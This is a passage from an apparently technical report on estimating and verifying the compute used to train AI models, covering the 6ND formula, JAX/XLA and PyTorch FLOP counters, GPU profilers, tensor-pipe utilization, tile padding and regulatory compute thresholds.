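In reinforcement learning the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generation has no backward pass, so it takes 2N FLOPs per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* adds up three costs: 2N to generate the answer, 2N to run it through a reference model, which keeps the new model from drifting too far from the old one, and 6N to train on it. The total is

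$$C \approx 10N \times \text{tokens},$$

or 8N per token without a reference model. The token count covers every sampled answer to every prompt, plus the prompt itself each time. For the model with 100 billion parameters, a trillion such tokens would take 1.0 × 10^24 FLOPs, compared with 6.0 × 10^23 for a trillion tokens of pre-training.

The 10N figure applies when the developer trains once on everything the model generates. If the developer discards some answers, generation and training have to be counted separately, at 2N for each token generated and 6N for each token used in training.

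Reinforcement learning makes a simple estimate harder for outsiders to produce. Developers sometimes publish the size of their pre-training data, but an outsider would also need the number of prompts used in reinforcement learning, the number of answers per prompt and the average length of an answer.

### Uses and limits

Developers can use the formula to estimate how many tokens they can train on before a run reaches a compute threshold. At a sequence length of 8,192, the example model needs 6.4 × 10^11 FLOPs per token with causal attention, so it would reach 10^25 FLOPs after about 15.6 trillion tokens. Using 6ND alone, the developer would expect to reach it after 16.7 trillion.

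Outsiders use the parameters-times-tokens formula because they often have no other way to estimate compute. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimated the emissions from training 5,227 popular open models, and used the formula for language models without disclosed emissions or energy use. It gave the coefficient's typical range as 5 to 8 and used 6. Full activation recomputation would bring the coefficient to 8 in hardware FLOPs. Lack of disclosure was a bigger problem than the coefficient. Of 4,387 repositories for text models, the paper classed 3,053 as having little or no usable information about training.

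The formula also helps catch mistakes. The language model for which the Commission converted H100-hours into 6.5 × 10^23 FLOPs has only 1 billion parameters. By 6ND, that much compute would correspond to 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest dataset in the annex. Even at 20% utilization instead of the assumed 50%, it would correspond to about 44 trillion. Either utilization was much lower than the Commission assumed, or the chips did work that 6ND doesn't cover, such as running a larger teacher model. The formula can't distinguish between these explanations, but the estimate needs a closer look.

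Agreement with published totals is only weak evidence that 6ND is accurate. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and 3.14 × 10^23 FLOPs, and 6ND gives 3.15 × 10^23. Most of the other models in the list match about as closely, including small ones for which attention should have added several per cent. The totals almost certainly came from the same formula, so the match is not evidence of how many operations the chips performed.

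Anyone who has a model's weights can count N and read off the number of layers and the width. The weights don't show how many tokens the developer trained on, how long the sequences were, or how many answers the model generated during reinforcement learning. Outsiders have to rely on the developer's account for those figures, and for N as well if the model is closed. An error in D changes the estimate by the same proportion. If the developer of the example model reported 12 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the estimate would fall from 9.0 × 10^24 to 7.2 × 10^24.

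## Reading the count from a compiled program or a framework counter

Anyone with access to the training code can count operations without working out a formula by hand. The code fixes the shape of almost every matrix product in a training step, and both JAX and PyTorch have tools that add up the operations. With these tools, nobody has to remember the attention term or choose the right parameter count. Their errors are harder to notice, though, because they return one number, usually without a list of what they left out.

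The count covers one execution of one program, normally one training step. The developer multiplies it by the number of steps to get a total, and has to repeat the analysis whenever the executable changes.

### The cost analysis in JAX

JAX can estimate FLOPs at two of the stages described earlier. `lowered.cost_analysis()` analyzes the program that JAX passes to the XLA compiler, and `compiled.cost_analysis()` analyzes the program after XLA has rewritten it for the target chip. Both return a set of named figures, with the FLOP estimate under `flops`. Neither method needs real data. JAX accepts placeholders with only a shape and a number type, so a developer can get an estimate for a very large model without loading its weights.

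The estimates for the lowered and compiled programs can differ a lot. According to JAX's *stages.py* (2022), the source file that defines both methods, the lowered estimate ignores compiler optimizations, which "may drastically affect the cost". XLA can reduce the count by computing a repeated expression only once, or raise it by duplicating operations to save memory. The lowered figure is therefore closer to model FLOPs and the compiled figure closer to hardware FLOPs, but neither matches exactly. If a developer asks for activation recomputation, JAX writes the repeated operations into the program before XLA receives it, so even the lowered figure can include them. JAX can also simplify a program before passing it to XLA. If the developer fixes x at 7 in JAX's example function, 2x + y, JAX does the multiplication itself and stores the answer, 14, so the program that reaches XLA contains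 a single addition.

JAX's developers describe the cost analysis as "intended for visualization and debugging purposes". They warn that the output may change between versions of JAX, or even between two calls of the same method. The output also depends on the backend, the part of XLA that targets a particular kind of chip. If a backend has no cost analysis, the method returns `None`. A script that treats `None` as zero would leave the program out of the total.

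The output format has already changed. In 2022 the compiled program's method returned a list of results. A later change, JAX's *Compute cost-analysis on only one HLO module*, prepared the method to return a single set of figures. JAX had never fully supported executables with several modules, so the restriction probably affected few totals, but a script written for the old format would fail on the new one. In the 2022 code, the same call can produce its figure in two ways. It uses an analysis built into the executable if the backend provides one, and otherwise runs a general XLA analysis on the program. If somebody else will check the total, the developer should record the software versions, the backend and the stage, and keep the printed program so the checker can repeat the count.

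### How XLA adds up the operations

XLA represents a program as a graph of high-level operations (HLO). Its HloCostAnalysis component computes the FLOPs and memory use of all the operations, according to OpenXLA's *HLO Passes*. The GPU backend has its own version, which sums the cost of each operation in the program, as thomasjoerg explains in *Cost Models in XLA GPU*.

The GPU compiler uses this sum mainly to decide which operations to fuse. It predicts running times for the fused and unfused versions from their operation counts, and fuses where that looks faster. When the XLA team plotted predicted times against measured ones, the relationship was mostly linear, and most of the outliers were within a factor of ten. These are errors in time rather than in FLOPs, but they show that rough estimates are enough for fusion decisions. The better of two versions of a loop body is the same whether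 the loop runs once or 48 times, so a compiler could ignore the number of repetitions and still make good decisions, even though its total operation count would be badly wrong.

### Loops, branches and programs split across chips

JAX does not guarantee how the estimate treats loops, and the treatment may differ between backends. This matters because developers often write a large model as a loop. The layers usually have the same structure, so the program can contain one layer and an instruction to repeat it. JAX provides the `scan` function for this and turns each `scan` into a single while-loop operation, which shortens compilation. If the developer writes an ordinary Python loop instead, JAX puts a separate copy of each layer in the program.

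A model with 48 layers and a width h of 8,192 has about 12h², or 805 million, parameters per layer. Training takes six FLOPs per parameter per token, so each layer takes 4.83 × 10^9 FLOPs per token and all 48 take 2.32 × 10^11, excluding the core attention calculation. If a backend counted the loop body once, it would report 4.83 × 10^9 for all the layers, which is 1/48 of the correct count.

For the whole model, the factor would be a little smaller, because the analysis would still count any work outside the loop in full. If that work equaled 1% of a layer's, the count would be too low by a factor of 47.5. A large vocabulary lowers the factor much more. With 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the output layer takes 6.29 × 10^9 FLOPs per token, more than a layer inside the loop, and the factor falls to about 21. Someone checking for this error should therefore not expect the ratio to equal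 the number of layers.

These errors multiply when loops are nested. To save memory, developers often split a batch into parts and process them one at a time in an outer loop. With 16 parts and an inner loop over 48 layers, a backend that counted each loop body once would understate the layers' arithmetic by a factor of 768.

A static counter can count a loop's operations correctly if it has the number of iterations. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) used its own counter for JAX programs, which multiplies the cost of a `scan` body by the number of iterations. This works because `scan` fixes that number in advance. If a loop runs until the data meet some condition, the number of iterations depends on the run, so a static counter has to assume one.

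Branches cause a similar problem. The same paper's counter gives a conditional the operation count of whichever branch has more operations, which yields an upper bound. Suppose a step has an optional branch that runs one time in ten and takes as many operations as the rest of the step. On average, the step takes 1.1 times as many operations as it would without the branch, but the counter would report twice as many, an overestimate of 82%.

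When a program runs on many chips, the estimate might cover one chip's share or the whole computation. The printed program in JAX's example records the number of partitions and replicas, both of which are 1. For a program split across 1,024 chips, confusing the two would make the total wrong by a factor of 1,024. A developer can check by compiling the same step of a small model for one chip and for eight. If the estimate falls to roughly an eighth, it covers one chip's share.

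A test for loops works the same way. The developer compiles the model with 24 layers and with 48, and the estimate should nearly double. If it barely changes, the analysis is counting the loop body only once. The developer can then write out one layer and two layers without a loop and compile both. For the model above with the large vocabulary, the estimates should be about 1.11 × 10^10 and 1.60 × 10^10 FLOPs per token. One layer accounts for the difference, 4.83 × 10^9, and adding 47 more layers to the first estimate gives 2.38 × 10^11 for the full model. However, a two-layer model is unlikely to overflow the chip's memory, so the extrapolated figure can leave out recomputation that the compiler adds to the full model.

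### Custom calls

Developers often write the most speed-critical kernels themselves. In XLA, such a kernel appears as a custom call, which OpenXLA's *XLA Custom Calls* describes as a way to tell the compiler about an external operation. The compiler has the shapes of the inputs and outputs, but not the arithmetic the kernel performs.

On TPUs, the cost analysis leaves out the arithmetic in these kernels. Developers write them in an extension of JAX named Pallas, and XLA has no cost model for the resulting calls. OpenXLA warns that two of the reports in XProf, Google's profiler, therefore show 0.0 billion FLOP/s and 0% use of the matrix unit while the kernel is running. One of its test cases is FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, on an input of 8 × 4,096 × 128. If those dimensions mean eight attention heads, 4,096 tokens and a width of 128 per head, one forward pass without a causal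 mask takes

$$4 \times 8 \times 4{,}096^2 \times 128 \approx 6.9 \times 10^{10} \text{ FLOPs.}$$

The test made ten passes in 28.4 milliseconds, so about 6.9 × 10^11 FLOPs would be counted as zero. CCL-Bench takes its TPU totals from a field that XLA writes into the trace, so they would presumably have the same gap.

The size of the error depends on which part of the model the custom kernel handles. In the previous section's example of a 100-billion-parameter model, a count that left out attention would fall 6% short on sequences of 8,192 tokens, well within the European Commission's 30% margin. On sequences of 131,072 tokens, it would fall 52% short and wrongly place the run below the European threshold.

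OpenXLA's warning is about TPUs, and the GPU backend may behave differently. According to thomasjoerg, XLA's GPU backend computes matrix products mostly with Nvidia's cuBLAS library and Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. If its cost analysis assigned zero operations to everything outside XLA's own generated code, it would miss nearly all the arithmetic in an ordinary model. The developer can check by compiling a single matrix product of known size and comparing the estimate with 2MNK, then repeating the test for each custom kernel.

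Google's *Unlocking TPU performance* (2026) explains how XProf can display the kernel code behind a custom call and the machine instructions the TPU executes. Somebody could in principle count the matrix instructions and convert them to FLOPs, but one of the text listings leaves out the bodies of inner loops, where a kernel does most of its arithmetic. XProf's detailed tracing places trace points only at intervals and fills in the times between them from estimated cycle counts. When OpenXLA's developers switched it on for the FlashAttention test on a TPU v6e, the trace grew from 19.8 to 127 megabytes and the attention kernel disappeared from the kernel statistics. It is simpler to derive a formula from the kernel's algorithm, multiply by the number of calls, and add the result by hand.

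XProf is more useful for separating out recomputation. OpenXLA's *HLO Op Stats Tool* describes a column that marks which operations are part of recomputation (also called rematerialization). A developer who reports to the European Commission could use this column to subtract those operations, as the guidelines allow. Like CCL-Bench's FLOP rates, the tool's bandwidth figures are part estimate and part measurement, because the compiler estimates the number of bytes and the profiler measures the duration.

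### Counters in PyTorch

PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as the Python code reaches it. Its dispatcher receives each operator, such as a matrix product, and chooses an implementation for the hardware. PyTorch's built-in counter, FlopCounterMode, intercepts operators at this point. It looks up a formula for each operator, applies it to the tensor shapes, and adds the result to a running total. The built-in formulas cover matrix products, convolutions and PyTorch's own attention operators.

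The counter follows the program as it runs, so it needs no assumptions about how many times a loop repeats or which branch the program takes. A layer that runs 48 times passes through the dispatcher 48 times, and a skipped branch adds nothing to the count. The count also includes activation recomputation, because the repeated operators go through the dispatcher again.

A framework counter adds nothing to the total for an operator that has no formula. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) had to supply its own formulas for operations that PyTorch didn't cover or modelled poorly. Kernels written in Triton can bypass the dispatcher. The counter missed them in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026), so the researchers went through the code line by line and counted the operations by hand.

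Such a gap can be large. Excluding the core attention computation, the feed-forward block accounts for two thirds of a standard layer's FLOPs. If a developer replaced that block with a Triton kernel and didn't register a formula for it, the counter would report only the remaining third. The omission wouldn't be visible in the total, and a developer who wanted a low figure could leave the formula out deliberately.

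Researchers also assign different FLOP counts to small operations, which has little effect on large models but matters more for smaller ones. A sigmoid function counts as three FLOPs per number in the paper on mixtures of experts and as one in *Classical Energies*. GELU, a similar function that many transformers apply inside the feed-forward block, counts as six in the first paper. In a layer 8,192 wide, GELU then adds 0.02% to the block's arithmetic in the forward pass.

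PyTorch's profiler, torch.profiler, can also report FLOPs when the `with_flops` option is set. According to its documentation, it uses formulas for matrix products and two-dimensional convolutions. In the PyTorch forum thread *Issues on pytorch profiler FLOPs counting with with_flops=True*, a user reported that many operators showed zero FLOPs, while simple additions and multiplications counted as one per element. A zero can therefore mean either that an operator does no arithmetic or that the profiler has no formula for it. The profiler also measures how long each operator takes, and dividing the estimated FLOPs by the measured time gives a hybrid rate, like MFU.

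Counters can disagree even on well-known models. *RF-DETR* (2025), a paper on models that detect objects in images, compared counts from FlopCounterMode and another tool, CalFLOPs, with published figures. The table gives each tool's count as a multiple of the published figure.

| Model | CalFLOPs | FlopCounterMode |
|---|---|---|
| D-FINE | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| YOLO11 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| LW-DETR | 1.38 | 1.92 |

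The paper's explanation is that LW-DETR's developers published multiply-adds instead of FLOPs. That fits FlopCounterMode's result of almost two. CalFLOPs' 1.38 doesn't fit either convention, so that tool may have missed some operations.

*Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) used both XLA's analysis and PyTorch's counter and found results within 3% of each other. The researchers ran XLA's analysis for a CPU to avoid the tile padding and compiler rewrites that come with GPUs and TPUs. The agreement is good evidence that both tools added up the required operations correctly, but it is not evidence of how many operations a GPU or TPU would have executed.

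### Why a counter that runs during training is still static

FlopCounterMode runs while the model trains, but it calculates the number of operations from tensor shapes rather than measuring it on the chip. For a matrix product, it reads M, N and K from the tensors and calculates 2MNK, so the count is the same on a laptop as on an H100. If the kernel fills its last tile with zeros, the count doesn't change. PyTorch can also run the counter on "meta" tensors, which have a shape but no contents, and the total is the same as for a real run even though the chip doesn't perform the multiplications.

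The counter can also include work that never finished. PyTorch sends operations to a GPU and usually continues without waiting for the results, so the counter can add an operation to the total before the GPU completes it. If the GPU then fails, the operation stays in the total.

For these reasons FlopCounterMode produces a static estimate, even during a live run. It does use the run's actual shapes, the number of times each loop ran and the branches the program took, all of which someone writing a formula in advance has to assume.

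Checking such a count against the hardware requires a profiler. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of neural networks on Nvidia's small Jetson computers, used Nsight Compute, Nvidia's profiler for individual kernels. It counted additions, multiplications and fused multiply-adds, treating each fused instruction as two operations. For tensor-core instructions, it multiplied the measured count by 2,048, a factor based on that generation of chip. Because the Jetsons could not supply all the necessary readings, *Pagoda* profiled the same models on a desktop GPU, assuming that a network's FLOPs don't depend on the hardware. That holds for model FLOPs, but padding and the choice of kernel can change hardware FLOPs from one chip to another.

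### Comparisons with hardware profilers

Some code contains operations that are hard to count without running it. Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Counting Without Running* using GPUFLOPBench, a collection of 577 kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. They ran each kernel on an RTX 3080 and used Nsight Compute to count its 32-bit (single-precision) and 64-bit (double-precision) operations. They classified the operations as easy to count from the source code in 204 kernels and hard to count in the other 373.

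Each hard kernel has at least one of five features. Special mathematical functions such as cosine appear in 62% of them, branches that depend on the data in 51%, division in 37%, calls to external libraries in 16%, and repeated expressions that the compiler may compute only once in 9%. Division, for example, adds operations that the source code doesn't show, because the compiler replaces it with an approximate reciprocal and several rounds of refinement, each of which uses fused multiply-adds. Double-precision division also includes a single-precision instruction, so a kernel can perform single-precision operations even if its source code uses only double-precision numbers.

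Bolet and colleagues tested three language models, not dedicated counting tools, on these kernels. The newest, GPT-5 mini, made almost no errors on the easy kernels. Its typical error was about 5% on kernels where data-dependent branches were the only difficulty. But on kernels that mix the two precisions, the reasoning models' single-precision counts were off by an average factor of about 3 million (10^6.5).

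This last result exaggerates how much the errors would affect a total operation count. The models generally predicted zero single-precision operations, and the score adds one to each count before comparing them. If a kernel performs 3 million single-precision operations and the model predicts none, the miss is therefore scored as a 3-million-fold error, even if the model correctly counts far more double-precision operations.

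Such hidden arithmetic should matter less in AI training, where nearly all the FLOPs come from matrix products. The benchmark also omits the 16-bit formats used for much of that work. Library calls and data-dependent branches are more relevant, because training relies on closed-source libraries and mixture-of-experts models route each token to particular experts during the run. In favour of static methods, Bolet and colleagues found the same floating-point operations in the code compiled for several generations of Nvidia GPU.

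A November 2026 follow-up, *Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts* (Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues, 2026), tested how much the compiled program helps. Three newer language models received the source code of GPU kernels, with or without the compiled machine instructions. The test covered 179 combinations of kernel, chip and software, using three Nvidia GPUs and one from AMD. With the machine instructions, the models' FLOP estimates came within a factor of 1.2 of the profiler's count in 59–88% of runs. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 88% with the instructions and 16% from source code alone.

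An estimate within a factor of 1.2 would satisfy the Commission's 30% margin, but the language models' estimates fell outside that range in between an eighth and two fifths of runs, which is too often to rely on a single estimate. The study did not test dedicated static counters, so these rates don't apply to XLA's analysis or to FlopCounterMode. For a checker, the study mainly shows that the compiled program is much better evidence than the source code.

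While choosing kernels, Bolet and colleagues also found one that no static method could count reliably. Its threads compete for access to the same memory and retry when they fail, and the number of retries depends on timing. With the same code and input, its FLOP count varied by 37% across the three Nvidia GPUs. The counts for six of the eight kernel families they considered varied by no more than 0.002%, so the operation count is very stable for most programs once the code and input are fixed.

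GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the AMD chip, where it came within a factor of 1.2 in 57–80% of runs, depending on the kernel, compared with 88–100% on the Nvidia chips. This was partly because AMD's convention counts "packed" instructions, which apply the same operation to two numbers at once, as if they handled only one. In one kernel, the profiler counted 173 operations per thread and the model estimated 218. Of the 45 extra operations, 18 were helper instructions for division that AMD doesn't count as arithmetic. The other 27 were additions and multiplications that the chip performed but the profiler didn't count.

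## Counting operations on the chip while it runs

The profiler in those comparisons, Nsight Compute, reads hardware counters for one kernel at a time. Its counts are detailed, but it slows a program too much to stay on for a whole training run. Operators of large clusters use a simpler measure, the share of time the tensor cores are busy. Collecting it adds almost no overhead, so it can continue for months. To turn that share into FLOPs, they also need the chip's clock speed and the number format of the arithmetic.

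### Instruction counters

For ordinary arithmetic, Nsight Compute counts the additions, multiplications and fused multiply-adds that the chip executes in each number format. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Roofline Performance Analysis for Deep Learning Applications*, combine them as

$$\text{FLOPs} = \text{add} + \text{mul} + 2 \times \text{FMA}.$$

The counters exclude threads that the program has masked off, so a skipped branch adds nothing to the count. They do include multiplications by padding zeros, because the chip performs them.

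Tensor cores need another formula because one instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers. On a V100, Yang and colleagues count the tensor instructions and multiply by 512:

$$\text{FLOPs}_{\text{tensor}} = 512 \times \text{instructions}.$$

The multiplier of 512 comes from the 2MNK rule. The V100's instruction multiplies an 8 × 4 block by a 4 × 8 block, which takes 2 × 8 × 8 × 4 = 512 operations. In the forum thread *Why the Compute Throughput's value is different from the actual Performance*, a user calculates that the A100, the next generation, has a 16 × 8 × 16 instruction worth 4,096 FLOPs. Using the V100's multiplier for that instruction would count only an eighth of the work.

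Descriptions of the hardware can also mislead. Pedersen and colleagues describe the V100's instruction as a 16 × 16 × 16 operation that performs 8,192 FLOPs, 16 times the figure that Yang and colleagues use. Presumably programmers write the larger operation, and the chip carries it out as 16 smaller instructions. If so, multiplying the hardware's instruction count by 8,192 would make the total 16 times too high.

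The multiplier also varies within a single chip. TF32, a reduced-precision format that lets tensor cores process 32-bit data, has instructions of at least two sizes, which perform 1,024 and 2,048 FLOPs. In *Number of floating point operations in one HMMA instruction*, Nvidia's staff say there are too many variants for a single answer and recommend newer counters that report the number of operations directly, without a multiplier. *How many FLOPs does one tensor_op_hmma instruction do?* lists these counters, which give separate figures for each input format and for sparse and dense instructions. Only recent software includes them. In *Tensor Core Flops*, a user couldn't find them in version 2025.2.1 of Nsight Compute, but version 2025.3.0 listed them.

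A developer can also count operations without knowing instruction sizes by multiplying tensor-core throughput by running time, as *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* does. The throughput counter must match the number format in use, such as BF16 or FP16 (the two common 16-bit formats), and the throughput and running time must come from the same run. In *How to measure Tensor FLOPs?*, a user found that the profiler had locked an RTX 3080, a consumer GPU, at 1,440 MHz instead of its usual 1,710 MHz. The chip ran at 25 trillion FLOP/s under the profiler and 29.8 trillion without it. Both runs performed the same number of operations, but multiplying the profiled rate by the normal running time would have missed 16% of them.

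### The cost of a detailed profile

A GPU can read only a few hardware counters at once, so Nsight Compute runs each kernel several times, according to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*. The tool saves the memory that the kernel can access, runs the kernel, restores whatever the kernel overwrote, and runs it again with the next set of counters. The hardware counters add very little overhead, but saving and restoring memory and rerunning the kernel add much more, as do metrics that require extra instructions inside the kernel.

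The profiler can also rerun the whole application once for each set of counters. This avoids copying memory, but every run has to launch the same kernels. Yang and colleagues had to force TensorFlow, the framework they were profiling, to behave deterministically, because it chose its algorithms by trial at the start of each run and the choices varied. If the profiler instead reruns each kernel separately, a kernel that waits for a message from the host computer usually hangs, because the message arrives only the first time.

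*PRoof* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls the overhead of such profiling prohibitive. The constraints are similar on AMD's chips. For *Chopper*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on eight MI300X GPUs and could collect only two or three counters at a time. Reading the counters also forced kernels that normally overlap to run one after another. The researchers therefore recorded timings and counters in separate runs and matched them afterwards, using ten training steps after ten warm-up steps.

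Ten profiled steps are 0.002% of a run of 500,000 steps. To get a total, the developer multiplies the operations measured per step by the number of steps in the training log. This assumes that the other steps did the same work. A total from a profiler therefore has some of the weaknesses of a compiler's estimate.

Profiler figures also need to be checked against work whose operation count is known. Marius Hobbhahn of Epoch AI tested a method based on Nsight Systems, another Nvidia profiler, on an older P100. The method recorded no FLOPs for some operations and counted one operation in an image model 16 times. A batch of 64 images should take 64 times as many FLOPs as a single image, but the measured ratio was different for some models, which revealed the problem. After Hobbhahn removed the duplicates, the count for the backward pass was about twice that for the forward pass, as the 6ND formula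 assumes.

A trace of a live run may contain no hardware count. *CCL-Bench 1.0* takes its TPU figures from the compiler and calculates its GPU figures from the model's architecture. The compiler's figure already covers all the chips in the run, so multiplying it by the number of chips would overcount the work.

### Tensor pipe activity

Nvidia's monitoring software for data centers, DCGM, reads counters continuously while jobs run normally. *Profiling*, in Nvidia's documentation, defines tensor activity as the fraction of cycles in which the tensor pipe was active. DCGM reports the average for each interval, once a second by default and up to ten times a second on request. The reading includes integer matrix instructions, which California's threshold also covers.

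A reading of 20% can mean that a fifth of the chip's processor blocks were busy all the time, that all of them were busy a fifth of the time, or something in between. The distinction doesn't affect the total. But DCGM can't attribute the activity to particular kernels, so an operator still needs a profiler to find out why a reading is low.

Nsight Compute and DCGM can't use the same counters at once, so the operator has to pause DCGM before profiling with Nsight Compute. The pause applies to every GPU that the same DCGM process monitors, and the readings are blank until it ends. If a steady run had blanks for a tenth of its length and a script treated them as zeros, the total would be 10% too low. Some chips also can't read certain groups of counters together, so DCGM alternates between the groups, and at high sampling rates it may return a zero for a counter it has not read yet.

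The records are small enough to keep. Measuring activity and clock speed every 30 seconds on 1,000 chips for 90 days produces about 520 million numbers, which fit on a laptop.

### From activity to utilization

Pedersen and colleagues start from tensor pipe activity (TPA):

$$\text{TPA} = \frac{\text{cycles executing tensor instructions}}{\text{total cycles}} \approx \frac{\text{actual FLOPs per cycle}}{\text{peak FLOPs per cycle}}.$$

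The approximation treats each active cycle as doing the full amount of work that the hardware can do in that format. This gives a fraction of the peak per cycle, but published peaks are per second and assume the maximum clock speed. A chip running at a lower clock does the same work in each cycle and completes fewer cycles per second. Multiplying by the ratio of the actual clock speed f to the maximum gives overall FLOP utilization:

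$$\text{OFU} = \text{TPA} \times \frac{f}{f_{\max}} \approx \frac{\text{actual FLOP/s}}{\text{peak FLOP/s}}.$$

The clock ratio can be a large correction. While an H100 multiplied matrices of side 16,384, its clock ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz and averaged 1,352 MHz, because the chip was managing its power and temperature. Its tensor cores can run at up to 1,830 MHz, so using activity alone would overstate the work by 35%.

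*Chopper* shows how the same problem could distort a comparison between two runs. Kurzynski and colleagues used two versions of the software that divides a model among GPUs. The main computing kernels were the same, but the average clock speed was 20–25% higher with the newer version, at nearly the same power. The older version therefore kept the matrix units busy for longer to do the same arithmetic, and an estimate based on busy time alone would give it a higher operation count.

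The peak in the denominator also depends on a clock speed. The H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s (132 processor blocks × 4,096 FLOPs per cycle × 1.83 GHz) uses the maximum clock of the tensor cores. The rest of the processor can run faster, at up to 1,980 MHz. Dividing the measured clock by 1,980 MHz and then multiplying by the published peak gives a total that is 7.6% too low. Using 1,980 MHz in both places raises the peak to 1,070 trillion FLOP/s but gives the correct total, because the maximum clock cancels out. The V100's peak has the same ambiguity. Yang and colleagues calculate 107 trillion FLOP/s from a clock of 1.312 GHz, whereas the published figure is 125 trillion. Multiplying a percentage of the lower peak by the higher one would overstate the work by 16%.

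Pedersen and colleagues found no public figure for the clock speed of the tensor cores in the newer GB200, so they used the general maximum of 2,062 MHz. At that speed, 148 blocks each performing 8,192 FLOPs per cycle give 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, which matches the published peak.

The first approximation, that an active cycle means full work, doesn't hold on every chip. The RTX 3080 in the forum thread was running TF32 products at its highest rate, yet Nsight Compute showed its tensor pipe as only 49.9% busy. With 16-bit inputs and 16-bit running sums, the reading was 97.9%. Another user suggested that consumer chips handle 32-bit sums at half speed and that the reading did not allow for this. Whatever the cause, multiplying 49.9% by the chip's peak would have given half the true total. An operator can check for this by running a matrix product of known size before relying on the conversion.

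### From utilization to a total

For n identical chips running for t seconds with a peak of P FLOP/s each, the total is

$$C = n \times t \times \overline{\text{OFU}} \times P,$$

where the bar means an average over all the chips and the whole period, including idle time. If 1,000 H100s average 25% for an hour in BF16, they perform

$$1{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 0.25 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \approx 8.9 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

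In FP8, an 8-bit format, the same reading corresponds to 1.8 × 10^21 FLOPs, because the H100's peak is twice as high as in BF16. At 25% utilization, 10,000 of these chips would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOPs in 47 days using BF16 and 23 days using FP8.

OFU doesn't depend on the number format, because the counter records busy cycles. This is convenient for finding inefficient jobs, but calculating the total number of operations also requires knowing the format. AMD's chips work in a similar way. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) compared 12 matched pairs of matrix instructions and found that an FP8 instruction did 2.00 times the FLOPs of an FP16 one in the same number of cycles. On a GB200, the theoretical peak rises eightfold from TF32 to the 4-bit format NVFP4, so OFU readings without a record of the format could only narrow the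 total to an eightfold range.

The developer's code may not show which number format the chip used. Pedersen and colleagues found that cuBLAS can send TF32 products to kernels that rely heavily on the 16-bit hardware. Nsight Compute's format-specific counters could show this, but tensor pipe activity can't.

Large runs often mix formats. For a job that used BF16, FP8 and NVFP4, Pedersen and colleagues calculated an effective peak,

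$$P_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum F_i}{\sum F_i / P_i},$$

where F_i is the number of FLOPs in format i and P_i is the peak for that format. Somebody has to supply the mix of FLOPs, and it matters whether a developer means a share of the operations or of the busy time. Suppose the 1,000 H100s do half their operations in BF16 and half in FP8. The effective peak is 1,319 trillion FLOP/s, and the total for the hour is 1.19 × 10^21. If they instead spend half their busy cycles on each format, the total is 1.34 × 10^21, or 12.5% more.

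Averaging activity and clock speed separately before multiplying them can also distort the result. Suppose a chip is 90% active at 1,350 MHz for half an hour and then idle at 1,980 MHz for half an hour. Multiplying the average activity by the average clock speed would overstate the work by 23%. Pedersen and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each activity reading by the clock reading taken with it, then averaging the products. A smaller error can remain if activity and clock speed change together within a single interval, because DCGM averages the activity over the interval but reads the clock at one instant.

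### Tile padding

Besides filling the last tile with zeros, newer kernels group tiles into clusters and round up to a whole number of clusters. For a matrix with M rows, tiles of T_M rows and clusters of C_M tiles, the number of rows the chip processes is

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \left\lceil \frac{\lceil M/T_M \rceil}{C_M} \right\rceil \times C_M \times T_M.$$

The same rule applies to the columns, and the dimension K has its own tiles. The chip then performs 2M_eff N_eff K_eff FLOPs instead of 2MNK.

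One of Nvidia's kernels uses tiles of 256 × 160, grouped in pairs along the first dimension. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix fills exactly 16 rows of tiles but 25.6 columns, which the kernel rounds up to 26, so the chip does 1.6% more arithmetic than necessary. A 4,352 × 4,096 matrix fills exactly 17 rows of tiles, but the kernel processes 18 because it works in pairs, which raises the excess to 7.5%.

Pedersen and colleagues measured padding by running single matrix products on an H100 and a GB200 and comparing Nsight Compute's operation count with 2MNK. They used every square matrix whose side was a multiple of 128, from 128 to 16,384, plus about 1,000 with random sides. For multiples of 128 at or above 4,096, the count exceeded 2MNK by 2–3% on average and never by more than about 9%. For random sizes in the same range, the excess averaged around 5% and reached about 12%. Below 512, it could be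 more than 50%, but large models rarely use such small matrices. TF32 products had more padding than the other formats because cuBLAS chose different kernels for them.

In *Chopper*, the AMD counters showed very little padding during training. The ratio of operations performed to operations required was visibly above one for only one type of matrix product, and only when the batch held a single sequence of 4,096 tokens. The model's main dimensions, 4,096 and 14,336, are both multiples of 256, which probably helped keep padding low.

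Padding can be predicted without a hardware counter if the kernel is known. Nvidia's nvJet kernels, which cuBLAS chose for most well-aligned matrices, have names that include their tile and cluster sizes. In every case Pedersen and colleagues tested, a formula based on those names came within 1,000 FLOPs of the profiler's count, which is in the hundreds of billions for a large matrix. An ordinary trace that lists kernel names would therefore be enough to convert a model-FLOPs estimate into hardware FLOPs for these kernels. Two other kernel families don't reveal all their tile sizes, so exact predictions for them need information from the run.

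### Tests against known work

Clock readings may introduce error because each is taken at a single moment. Pedersen and colleagues recorded a GB200 once a second for 3,000 seconds while it multiplied matrices, then discarded readings to imitate slower sampling. They tested three matrix sizes and a job that switched between large and small matrices every ten seconds. With one reading every 30 seconds, the 95% interval was within 0.22 percentage points of the one-second result. OFU was about 55%, so a difference of that size would change a total by 0.4%. The comparison can't reveal errors that the one-second readings share, but it shows that slow sampling isn't a serious problem for long, steady jobs. The tensor activity counter averages over at most 30 seconds, so operators should read it at least that often.

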